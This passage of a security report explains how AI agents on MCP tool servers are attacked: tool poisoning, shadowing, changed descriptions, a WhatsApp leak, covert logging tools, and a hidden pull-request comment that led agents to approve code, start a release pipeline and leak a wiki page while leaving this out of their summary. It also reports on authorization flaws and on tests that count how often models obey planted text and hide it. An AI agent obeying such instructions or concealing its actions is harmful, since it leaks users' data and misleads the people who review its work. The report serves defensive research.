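The calendar and Sentry attacks went through honest servers that passed on a stranger's text. An attacker can also write a tool server and get people to install it. Maloyan and Namiot (*Breaking the Protocol*, 2026) looked at 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% had users run code directly from a GitHub address without checking it for tampering.

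A malicious server can influence the agent before the agent uses any of the server's tools, because the host adds the tools' descriptions to the model's context as soon as it connects to the server. Trail of Bits, a security firm, named this "line jumping" in its blog post *Jumping the line*. In a tool description, the firm falsely stated that the user's operating system required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix let any account on the computer read and change the user's files. The applications the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

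Users could still notice the prefix if they were prompted to approve each command. But as Trail of Bits pointed out, people often turn to an assistant for tasks at the edge of their knowledge, where they are bad at judging unfamiliar commands.

### Poisoning, shadowing and changed descriptions

Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's description or in other text that a server supplies about its tools. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025). The company gave Cursor, a coding application, a tool that added two numbers. The agent followed an instruction in the tool's description to read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation request did not show the key.

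Tool shadowing is a kind of poisoning in which one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to an honest email server and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about email, and the agent sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the addition tool.

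A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs called a "rug pull".

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a changed description. The agent again ran in Cursor, connected to two servers. The honest one could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and the attacker's offered a fact of the day.

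1. The user installed the attacker's server, whose description was harmless at that point, and approved it.
2. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. Cursor did not alert the user to the change.
3. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the chat history it had already read.
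4. Cursor asked the user to confirm. The prompt showed a phone number and a short greeting. A long run of spaces had pushed the chat history off the right-hand edge, where the user could see it only by scrolling sideways.

The agent used the user's own WhatsApp account through the honest server and never called the attacker's tool, so a list of its calls would not have included the attacker's server. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the attacker was the recipient. A sandbox around the malicious server wouldn't have helped either, since that server only supplied text.

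The host displayed a consent prompt for the right call, but the prompt failed because it showed only part of what the user was approving. This would have been easy to fix, but *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Claude Desktop and Cline, another coding tool, still had to scroll sideways to read long inputs.

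Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent leaked the victim's contacts, but the company found this version harder and had to disguise the message as part of the server's own output. The company suggested that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. That would make sense, because models are supposed to learn how to use a tool from its description. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that most models rarely follow ordinary commands planted in a web page.

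### Approval that does not cover later changes

Many hosts start a registered server every time the computer starts, without asking the user again. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, calls this a "configure once, run always" model. A single approval therefore covers whatever descriptions the server supplies later.

Microsoft (2026) described how this could happen in a business. A finance team builds an agent to handle suppliers' invoices and connects it to an outside server that checks bank details. A manager approves the server without a security review. Later, someone adds an instruction to the tool's description to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to the next check. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, gets a normal answer and has no sign that the invoice summary went out with the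 request. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the example illustrates a pattern and does not report a named victim.

In this case the agent does call the attacker's server, as the finance team intended. The query for the invoices runs with the analyst's permissions, and the outgoing call goes to an approved address. Microsoft advises companies to treat a change to a tool's description like a change to the agent's instructions, and to review it before it takes effect.

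A host can enforce this by pinning. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, of the description that the user approved, and compares it with the current one. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) states the goal as a property called tool integrity. At every step *i* where the agent calls a tool *t*,

def*ᵢ*(*t*) = def*approved*(*t*)

The framework requires a tool's definition at the time of the call to be the one that the user approved. It presents this as a defence against both changed descriptions and shadowing, but the WhatsApp attack would satisfy the requirement. The agent called only WhatsApp's tools, whose definitions had not changed, and the changed definition belonged to a tool it never called. To stop the attack, the host has to check every description before adding it to the context, even if the agent never calls that tool.

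Pinning also doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. A host could check descriptions for suspicious instructions before the model reads them, but Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven hosts they tested had no such check. Six of the seven used the same model but produced different results, so the choice of host also affects the risk.

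### A covert logging tool

Invariant Labs demonstrated that one server can misuse another's tools, but did not show how often this works. Similarly, *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a weather server that obtained a user's banking information by having the agent fetch it from a separate banking server.

In *Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers connected agents to several servers for different purposes and compromised one of them. The compromised server offered a covert tool that logged whatever the agents passed to it. Across 360 interactions, the agents called this tool on their own 90.7% of the time, and it captured every banking operation they carried out through another server.

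In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in more detail. Their malicious server had a logging tool and a second tool whose description contained an instruction to log each completed task. The agent was to record the user's request, the name of the server it had used, that server's response and its own answer. The researchers ran 555 tasks on five honest servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's, with four models.

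GPT-5 could not produce a valid tool call in two of the twenty combinations of model and server. In the other eighteen, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of tasks. When it did, it recorded 77% to 96% of the four items correctly. The newer models were no safer. GPT-5 made the call every time on GitHub, PayPal and the map service Mapbox, while the older GPT-4o did so in 63% to 86% of tasks on the same servers.

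Users would have had little reason to suspect an attack, since the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points in sixteen of the eighteen combinations. The main exception was GPT-5 on GitHub, where the share fell from 72% to 51%. The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Hu and colleagues tried only one configuration of each and gave no success rate.

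The wording of the description had a large effect. A plain instruction to use the logging tool worked at best 12% of the time on GPT-4o. The best version worked 67% of the time once the researchers specified when to call the tool, gave an official-sounding reason and warned against skipping the call. Many companies do require logging, so such a request isn't obviously suspicious.

Defences that examine text did poorly. Without a defence, GPT-4o made the extra call in 63% of the GitHub tasks. Three defences, one of which had another model audit the descriptions, reduced this only to 55–60%. A separate detector caught 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also flagged 136 of 159 honest ones. Hu and colleagues explain that honest descriptions also often contain instructions about when and how to use a tool.

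### Whether one weak server exposes everything

*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* generalizes its results into the weakest-link property, which states that data within an agent's reach can be no more confidential than the least secure connected server allows. The paper attributes this to MCP's shared context.

The attack requires a shared context, but that isn't enough. Hu and colleagues list three conditions: the user must have enabled the malicious server alongside the one the task needs, the host must show the malicious description to the model, and the host's rules must let the agent call the logging tool without a separate check that would block it. Only the second condition concerns the context. A host that blocked PayPal's data from being passed to an unrelated server would stop the logging attack even if the model had read both servers' text.

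The property also assumes that the agent obeys, which GPT-4o failed to do in more than a third of the GitHub tasks, and that the data can be sent to the attacker. A malicious server running on the user's computer without network access could collect data but couldn't send it out itself. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis by Docker in which 33% of MCP tools allowed unrestricted network access. Even a server without such access could use shadowing to send data out through another server's tool, as the WhatsApp attack did.

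Most of these assumptions hold for an ordinary user who has clicked "always allow", so the property is a sensible guide for anyone deciding whether to install one more server. But agents have also leaked data by combining honest servers, so the property does not imply that data is safe if every server is secure. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines one such case, in which a web page with hidden instructions led an agent to read a local file through one server and send it out through another. The paper traces the theft to four controls that failed together. Among these failures, untrusted text entered the model's context, one workflow combined both servers' authority, and each action looked valid by itself in the records.

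### Isolation between servers and what it costs

Maloyan and Namiot analysed the December 2024 version of MCP and blamed its design for cross-server attacks. They found that the specification set no isolation boundaries between servers, and that the model's context mixed all the servers' output with no record of which server each piece came from.

The design principles of the Model Context Protocol keep servers apart as programs but leave each host to decide how far to isolate the servers' text. The protocol's July 2026 revision recommends that servers identify themselves in every result (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). This adds little, because a malicious server chooses the name it reports and the host already knows which connection a result came through. Hosts lack a rule for using their knowledge of the connection once the text is in the context.

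Maloyan and Namiot measured the effect of MCP's design by running 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024, first with tools connected through MCP and then with the same tools called directly. Cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. They summarized the increase across attack types as 23–41%, although the smallest difference in their results was 16.6 percentage points.

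The size of the gap is hard to explain, because an agent that calls its tools directly also reads all their results in one context, and the researchers kept the tools and the planted text the same. Their figures are better evidence that such attacks work than that MCP is the cause.

They also varied the number of servers, always with one under the attacker's control. The attack success rate rose from 47.8% with one server to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. More servers made the agent less safe, though the increase per added server shrank.

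Their most useful result compares three rules for letting data pass from one server to another. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
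| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user cut successful attacks by about half, but the agent completed about seven fewer tasks in every hundred. A complete ban stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent failed at about a third of the tasks it could otherwise have completed. Maloyan and Namiot also tried simply instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, and 47.2% of attacks still succeeded.

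The middle row assumes that users read each prompt carefully, though Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that users may not. Even a careful reader could have approved the WhatsApp message, because Cursor's prompt hid most of it.

### What ATTESTMCP adds

Maloyan and Namiot propose ATTESTMCP, an extension to MCP. Each server would need a signed certificate listing the kinds of features it may offer, and would attach to every message a code that proves which server sent it. The host would have to ask the user before passing data from one server to another.

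The extension would also label requests that a server makes through sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. Without a label, such a request can look as if the user wrote it, and attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time. This part of the proposal is less important now because the July 2026 revision deprecated sampling. Developers should no longer build it into new software, though it will keep working for at least a year.

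In the researchers' tests, ATTESTMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for attacks between servers to 8.7%. But 8.7% is also the rate for a complete ban on passing data. ATTESTMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, and attacks between servers succeeded 31.7% of the time under that setting. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The 8.7% figure is best quoted with the share of tasks the agent completed under a ban, which was 61.8%.

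ATTESTMCP would slow an agent down very little. Its checks add a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the host has stored the certificate, while a model typically takes between half a second and two seconds to respond. Running the system would be a bigger burden. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would have to issue certificates, verify who runs each server and cancel a hijacked account's certificate within four hours. The volunteers who maintain many MCP servers would also have to take part. Until they did, hosts would accept servers without certificates and merely warn the user. Maloyan and Namiot concede that if most servers never adopted the system, users would leave it in this mode and gain nothing.

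A certificate would also do little against the server in the invoice example. That server had a real owner and the finance team's approval, so it could have qualified for one. The paper's sample certificate names the server and its general features but does not cover the wording of its tool descriptions, so the owner could change a description without invalidating the certificate. To detect such a change, a host would need pinning as well.

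### Tasks that need several servers

A complete ban often blocks the very tasks people connect several servers to do. Ana's assistant, for instance, could no longer send a contract to her lawyer. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of reading a configuration file through one server and then querying a database through another. They accept that MCP's designers chose to put combining tools ahead of isolating them, and object only that users never explicitly agreed to this.

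Web browsers, by contrast, keep each site from reading other sites' data, which protects a bank's page from a malicious page in the next tab. Lee (2026) describes a browser agent whose task is to read an article in one tab and send an email about it through Gmail. To do this, the agent must carry text from one site to the other, across the boundary that the browser maintains.

Some combinations of servers are more useful than others, though. Email and calendar servers often need each other's data, but a weather server has little use for a bank balance, so a host could block that exchange and lose almost nothing. The ban that Maloyan and Namiot tested treated all exchanges alike, so it probably caused more tasks to fail than a more selective rule would.

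Tasks need data to pass between servers far more often than they need one server to set rules for another's tools. A host can't make a model ignore a tool description it has read, but the host can leave out descriptions the task doesn't need. Trail of Bits advises users to disable servers they aren't using. If the fact-of-the-day server had been disabled, the agent would have sent the WhatsApp message to the right person.

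For servers that a task does need, Hu and colleagues suggest that the host separately authorize certain calls, such as those that carry one server's data to another or aren't needed to answer the user. They did not test this. The invoice agent would be a difficult case because it has to send a supplier's bank details to the outside server to check them. The host would have to allow that and still detect that thirty unpaid invoices had nothing to do with the check. An analyst could probably tell if the authorization prompt showed everything the agent was about to send.

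## A pull request that made an agent use its reviewer's credentials

The attacker in the invoice example had to control a tool server that the finance team had approved. On July 21, 2026, the security company Manifold published an attack that required only the ability to propose a code change. The attack worked through Microsoft's official tool server for Azure DevOps, a service companies use to store code, review changes and release software.

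Azure DevOps divides a company's work into projects, and a developer may have access to one or many. Besides code, a project can contain wiki pages and pipelines, which automatically build, test or release a program. The tool server lets an agent work with all of these, and it makes every call with the credentials of the person running the agent.

### What the reviewer saw and what the agent read

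A contributor who opens a pull request writes a description of the change for the reviewer. In Azure DevOps, the description can include HTML comments, which a web browser doesn't show to the reviewer but an agent receives in full. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, explains how Manifold's researcher Francisco Rosales used this difference.

Rosales hid instructions in such a comment. When a reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent carried out four steps.

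1. It approved the pull request.
2. It started the production release pipeline of a different project, Payments, to which the attacker had no access.
3. It read a confidential wiki page in that project.
4. It posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them.

The hidden text also directed the agent to leave all of this out of its summary for the reviewer.

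There is less evidence for the first step, the approval, than for the others. *Invisible Ink* lists it among the instructions and reports that the agent followed them all, but Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes the same sequence without it. The step was feasible, because Microsoft (2026) had announced in April that agents could vote on pull requests through the hosted version of the server.

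If the agent did approve the change, that may be the most serious part of the attack. Companies require reviews so that nobody can change important code alone. Where one approval is enough, the agent's approval under the reviewer's name could have allowed the attacker's code to be merged without the reviewer agreeing to it.

Starting the pipeline was a different kind of harm from the leak, because an unplanned release could expose a payment system's customers to unfinished software even if no data left the company.

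Manifold confirmed that the attack worked on two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither Underhill nor *Invisible Ink* gives a success rate or mentions whether the agents asked the reviewer before making each call.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already filtered hidden text out of issues, and the same filter on Azure DevOps descriptions would have stopped this version of the attack. An attacker could still write the instructions in visible text and hope that a busy reviewer doesn't read the description before handing the work to an agent. Underhill points out that some companies start agent reviews automatically, so there may be no human reader.

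### Who was the deputy

Manifold called the flaw a confused-deputy problem, and the parts match Hardy's story about the Tymshare compiler closely.

| Part | Tymshare | Azure DevOps |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The reviewer's agent |
| The person who lacked authority | A customer | A contributor with access to one project |
| The authority misused | The compiler's license to write in the company's directory | The reviewer's permissions in other projects |
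| The means of misdirection | A file name | Instructions in a hidden comment |
| What the attacker reached | The billing records | The Payments pipeline and wiki page |
| What checked permission | The operating system | Azure DevOps |

In both cases, the permission check correctly confirmed that the reviewer was allowed to run that pipeline and read that page.

Hardy's customer, however, ran the compiler himself, while Rosales's attacker had to wait for someone else to start the agent. The attacker's access therefore depended on who reviewed the pull request. *Invisible Ink* notes that reviewers are usually more senior than contributors and have access to more projects. On a team where contributors pick their reviewers, an attacker could choose whose permissions the agent uses.

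Farhan Shahnewaz, an engineer at Microsoft, argues in InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) that the server's use of the developer's own permissions is an advantage, because the assistant gets exactly the access the developer has and there is no long-lived token in a settings file for someone to steal. Both points are sound, and an agent with more authority than its user would be a danger in itself, as the compiler was. But Rosales's attack did not need a stolen token or any permission that the reviewer lacked.

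Secure.com recommends limiting the agent to the project under review and loading only the tools that a review requires. Either measure would have kept the agent away from the Payments project. Limiting the agent to one project would not have prevented the approval, because the pull request belonged to that project. To prevent that, the team would also have to remove the voting tool and have reviewers vote themselves, which would take each of them one click.

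### Spotlighting and the tool that lacked it

Spotlighting, a partial defence Microsoft already had against planted text, marks text from untrusted sources so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Microsoft (2025) lists spotlighting and more robust standing instructions among its preventive measures, which the company backs up with tools that detect attacks.

In an April guide for developers, Microsoft (2025) describes delimiters, which show the model where outside text begins and ends, and datamarking, which adds special markers to set untrusted text apart. A developer could, for example, replace every space in a stranger's email with an unusual character, so that each sentence is marked, even in the middle of a long message. Delimiters alone are easier to defeat, because an attacker who guesses the closing marker can type it and continue as though the untrusted part had ended.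 Developers can make guessing harder by generating a new random marker each time.

The Azure DevOps server put delimiters around wiki pages and pipeline output, but not around pull request descriptions. The omission mattered because someone with access to a single project can write a description for a reader with access to many. Such gaps are likely when programmers add delimiters to one tool at a time. A server that marked every result at a single point, just before sending it to the host, would also cover tools added later.

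The leaked page came from a tool that did use spotlighting, so the agent presumably received the secrets with markers around them. The markers were meant to keep the model from obeying instructions in the page, but they didn't limit where the agent could send the page's text. A company needs some other control to stop confidential text from going out.

Marking the description as well would probably have made the attack harder. According to Underhill, Manifold's researchers also thought that spotlighting makes attacks harder but doesn't eliminate the risk. The markers are more text in the same context, and the model may ignore them. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by tags. This suggests that a well-disguised instruction could get past the markers, though they studied chat tags rather than spotlighting.

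Even reliable markers would not change the agent's permissions. When the model proposes to open the wiki page, Azure DevOps checks the reviewer's permissions, and the result is the same whether or not the planted text was marked. A permission boundary would refuse the call regardless of how the planted text had affected the model. The labels that Microsoft and GitHub developed for GitHub's server are closer to such a boundary because the host enforces them.

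### Microsoft's response

Manifold reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which acknowledged and triaged it. As of July 22, Microsoft had not released a fix, and the flaw had no CVE number, according to *Invisible Ink*.

Two weeks later, Microsoft made the hosted version of the server generally available. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) does not mention the flaw. It recommends the hosted version over the local one, which runs on a developer's computer, and says that Microsoft recently aligned the two versions' tools. Claude Code could not yet connect to the hosted version in August, so Manifold presumably used the local one in its test with Claude Code. Microsoft can fix the hosted server for all its users at once, but people who run the local server have to install the new version to get a fix.

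### What an access token tells a server

Rosales's attack passed every permission check because of what the checks covered. MCP bases its authorization on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. A connection to a remote tool server works roughly like this.

1. The client reads a document that the tool server publishes, which names the authorization server to use.
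2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The user logs in and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes.
3. The client names the tool server it wants to use, and the authorization server issues a token for that server. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes these tokens as short-lived.
4. The client attaches the token to each request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the tool server then checks that the token is valid, that it covers the action, and that the server's own rules allow the call.

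A token names the server it is meant for, called its audience, and other servers must refuse it. For example, the owner of the fact-of-the-day server from the WhatsApp attack could not use a token meant for that server to open the victim's Azure DevOps account. This helps protect against a malicious server, but it would not have stopped Rosales's attack, because the agent used a credential with the service it was meant for.

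Scopes define which kinds of action a token allows. One scope might cover reading code and another starting pipelines. A credential without permission to start pipelines would have prevented the second step of the attack. But scopes don't restrict the purpose of an action. A developer who reviews code in the morning and releases software in the afternoon needs both permissions. If one token carries both, an agent using it for the morning's review can also release software.

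When the agent requested the wiki page, the server checked that the request carried the reviewer's credentials, that the reviewer had access to the page, and that the call was allowed, but nobody checked why the agent made the request.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, set out what a full check would need. They describe a tool call by seven elements:

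- the chain of people and programs on whose authority it rests
- the operation
- its target
- its arguments, meaning the inputs to the tool
- the scope that the user delegated
- the time and session in which it happens
- evidence of where the content behind it came from

A token can identify the user, the permissions and the expiry time, and the request specifies the operation, the target and the arguments. Neither shows where the idea for the request came from. In this case, it came from the contributor who wrote the hidden comment.

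Surapani and colleagues draw the distinction with two graphs. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, including from one agent to another. Here, the reviewer had properly delegated authority to the agent. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. Here, the contributor's text went through the description into the agent's context, and from there to the calls. Azure DevOps appears in both graphs because it supplied the planted text and also carried out the agent's actions. The researchers want software to check both graphs at the time of each call. They describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted text causes an agent to act with a person's authority.

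That is a good account of what went wrong, but the second graph is harder to build than to draw because the host can't be certain which passage prompted a particular call. Surapani and colleagues themselves list enforcement while an agent is running as one of the main unsolved problems.

Azure DevOps is better placed than Ana's mail server to detect a suspicious request. It had just returned one contributor's description when it received a request, under the same account, for secrets from a project that the contributor couldn't open. If it kept a record of the earlier call, it could flag that sequence as suspicious. Legitimate work also crosses projects, so asking the reviewer to confirm would be better than refusing outright.

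### What the July 2026 revision changed

A week after Manifold published its finding, the MCP project released a major revision of the standard, dated July 28. Its main purpose was to make servers easier to run at large scale, but it also changed parts of the authorization process.

The biggest change was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client and a server opened each connection with an exchange of messages, and a session identifier linked the requests that followed. Each request now contains the details the server needs, so a company can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer. To compare a call with earlier ones, a server has to keep its own record and tie it to the user's identity.

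Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this moves the burden of security from the protocol to the people who build and run the software. He is particularly worried about handles, such as the label for a stored shopping basket, and warns that anyone who can read or plant one can use it as a credential. This is true only if the server ignores the MCP guidance to check the caller every time.

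The revision also changes how a client proves which program it is. Many clients used dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself with an authorization server. The preferred method is now for someone to register the client in advance. The second choice is a Client ID Metadata Document, a description of the client that its developer publishes at a web address. That address serves as the client's identifier. Dynamic registration remains as a fallback, but InfoQ reports that the project plans to remove it after the summer of 2027.

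The revision also guards against confusion between authorization servers. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, their responses now identify the issuer in a form the client can verify. The Model Context Protocol's change list (2026) also requires clients to store credentials separately for each authorization server and not use one server's credentials with another. Without these rules, a malicious authorization server could try to collect credentials that belong to a legitimate one.

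Descope, a login software vendor, counts six new authorization requirements and says they all formalize what mature authorization servers already did. The rule that ties a token to one server has been mandatory since mid-2025, but authorization as a whole was optional in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol (2025)) and still is.

These measures help a server establish which program is calling and who vouches for it. Both were clear in Rosales's attack, because the calls came from the reviewer's own agent, which the reviewer had authorized.

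Step-up authorization is more relevant to his attack. A client can start with narrow permissions and request more when a task needs them. If the reviewer's agent had started with permission only to read and comment on code, its attempt to start a pipeline would have triggered a request for wider access. The reviewer might then have wondered why a code review needed to release software. But as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the revision clarifies that clients should keep earlier permissions when they request new ones. If the reviewer had approved a genuine release earlier that day, the agent would still have had that permission during the next review, and the reviewer would have seen no new request. To prevent this, the host would have to discard the wider token when the task ended.

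Microsoft's login service, Entra, also limits the revision's effect on Azure DevOps. In August, Entra supported neither dynamic registration nor Client ID Metadata Documents, so Claude Code, ChatGPT and Cursor couldn't connect to the hosted server, and their users had to keep running the local one. Microsoft was also working on support for clients registered in advance, the option that the revision prefers. InfoQ points out that standardizing how programs call tools doesn't ensure that a particular login service will accept those programs.

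### Servers that don't check who is calling

Azure DevOps at least established whose account each call used. Many tool servers don't check even that, according to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026). When a server can't distinguish between callers, permission that a user gives for one also covers the others. Huang, Dai and colleagues call this caller identity confusion.

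One example is a tool server for the messaging service Slack that logs in with a powerful token when it starts. It uses that login for every later call without checking who made the call. Anyone who can send calls to the server can read and post messages without a password. Slack receives a valid credential each time, so it cannot tell whether the owner or someone else made the call.

The researchers built a program called MCPAuthChecker to find such servers. It locates the code that runs when a call arrives and follows each path to a sensitive operation, such as reading a file or running a command. It looks along each path for an authorization check that applies to that particular call. If the code contains some authorization but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server, sends it a call and records whether the operation succeeds.

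The researchers examined 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and judged 2,846 of them, or 46.4%, to be insecure. Their breakdown by type of flaw gives the following totals, with some servers counted more than once:

- 1,279 servers had no authorization check
- 1,639 checked during operation but relied on stored information or on checks that they applied inconsistently
- 242 checked once, for example at startup, and reused the result for all later calls

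The paper's breakdown doesn't support its abstract's statement that most servers rely on authorization that persists after the first approval. Only 4% of the sampled servers clearly authorized once and then treated every caller alike, and adding every server in the middle group would raise the share to 31% at most. The headline figure therefore mainly reflects missing and incomplete checks.

The figure could also be too low or too high. The breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those would raise the insecure share to 53%. But in a test on 100 sample projects, the researchers' program found only about nine in ten of the authorization checks, and a missed check could make a secure server look insecure.

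Popular servers were no more likely to be secure. Of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, 23 were secure. That is a small sample, but the share was 35%, compared with 48% of servers with 50 stars or fewer.

An attacker also has to be able to reach the server. In live tests, Huang and colleagues sent calls through a program that gives remote and local servers the same interface, so their results show how a server would respond to a stranger's call, but not whether a stranger could make one. Many local servers accept calls only from the application that started them. Kale cites a late-April scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. That count doesn't show how many had the flaws in the study.

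A smaller part of the study provides firmer evidence of real danger. The researchers examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Two of the projects already had CVE numbers for similar problems, and a third had fixed the flaw in its latest release.

Huang and colleagues blame server developers rather than MCP, which permits a server to store an authorization but does not specify which callers it should cover. MCP seems to deserve some of the blame too, given how many developers got this wrong. Either way, servers should tie each authorization to a caller and check it on every call. This would block a stranger who contacts the Slack server directly. It would not have stopped Rosales's attack, because the contributor never contacted the tool server, and the check would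 have recognized the reviewer's agent and let it through.

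## How often models obey planted instructions

The Pac-Man, calendar and Azure DevOps attacks showed that an agent can obey a stranger's text, but not how often it does. Developers and outside testers have measured this, and their results vary widely. In a single document, Anthropic reports attack success rates from 0% to 91% for one model, Claude Opus 5. Most of the spread comes from the setting, the number of attempts and how well the attacker had prepared.

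### How the tests work

Most tests follow a design that AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, made common. A tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarizing an inbox, and plants an instruction in something the agent will read during the task. A program then checks whether the agent followed the planted instruction.

In a fixed test, every model faces the same list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responds, rewrites the text and tries again. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that defences that looked strong on fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted. Some of those defences had reported that no attacks succeeded at all, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

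### A public contest with 272,000 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute and some of the companies whose models were attacked.

The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots. Each participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a pull request description. Participants could read the conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could see its response before trying again. Real attackers rarely know this much. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that did not reveal it.

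Every model obeyed some planted instructions. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants' attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all of them. Attacks worked 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools, like Ana's assistant, compared with 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents.

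These rates count only attacks in which the agent obeyed and hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. More resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried it out in 1% to 3% of attempts. An attacker who wants Ana's contract may not care whether she finds out afterwards, so the rates that include unhidden actions are the relevant ones for her.

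Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the agent's task as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The most successful technique overall was imitating the model's own reasoning, as Ye and colleagues' results on writing style would suggest.

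The models in the contest date from 2025, and newer ones have done better on attacks of this kind.

### Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic published the one for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It includes five tests of prompt injection, with the following results for Fable 5.1.

| Setting | Source of the attacks | Attempts allowed | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
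|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and computer use | Fixed list from Gray Swan's contests | Up to 15 | At least one success: 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding | Automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Stronger automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
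| Computer use | Automated attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browser | Fixed list, written to beat an older Claude model | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% |

The extra safeguards are separate detectors. One inspects tool results before the model acts on them and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser test, another blocked tool calls that looked dangerous.

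The automated attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan product. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones, including Fable 5.1.

In the two coding tests, the results depended heavily on the attacker. The weaker version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.7% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a version for longer and on more varied attacks, and that version had a 90.9% success rate on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic treats the second test as a stress test, because real attackers don't know the target system this well and risk detection each time they try.

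Results from a fixed list of attacks can change when testers update the list. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic released Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against it within 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8%, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks included.

Many of Fable 5.1's failures involved a separate safeguard against hacking. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

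Fable 5.1's zero is remarkable, but the requests it received were not a random sample, because the classifier selected them and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Users get answers from whichever model the product routes their requests to, so the 56.9% and 12.8% describe the product better than the zero does.

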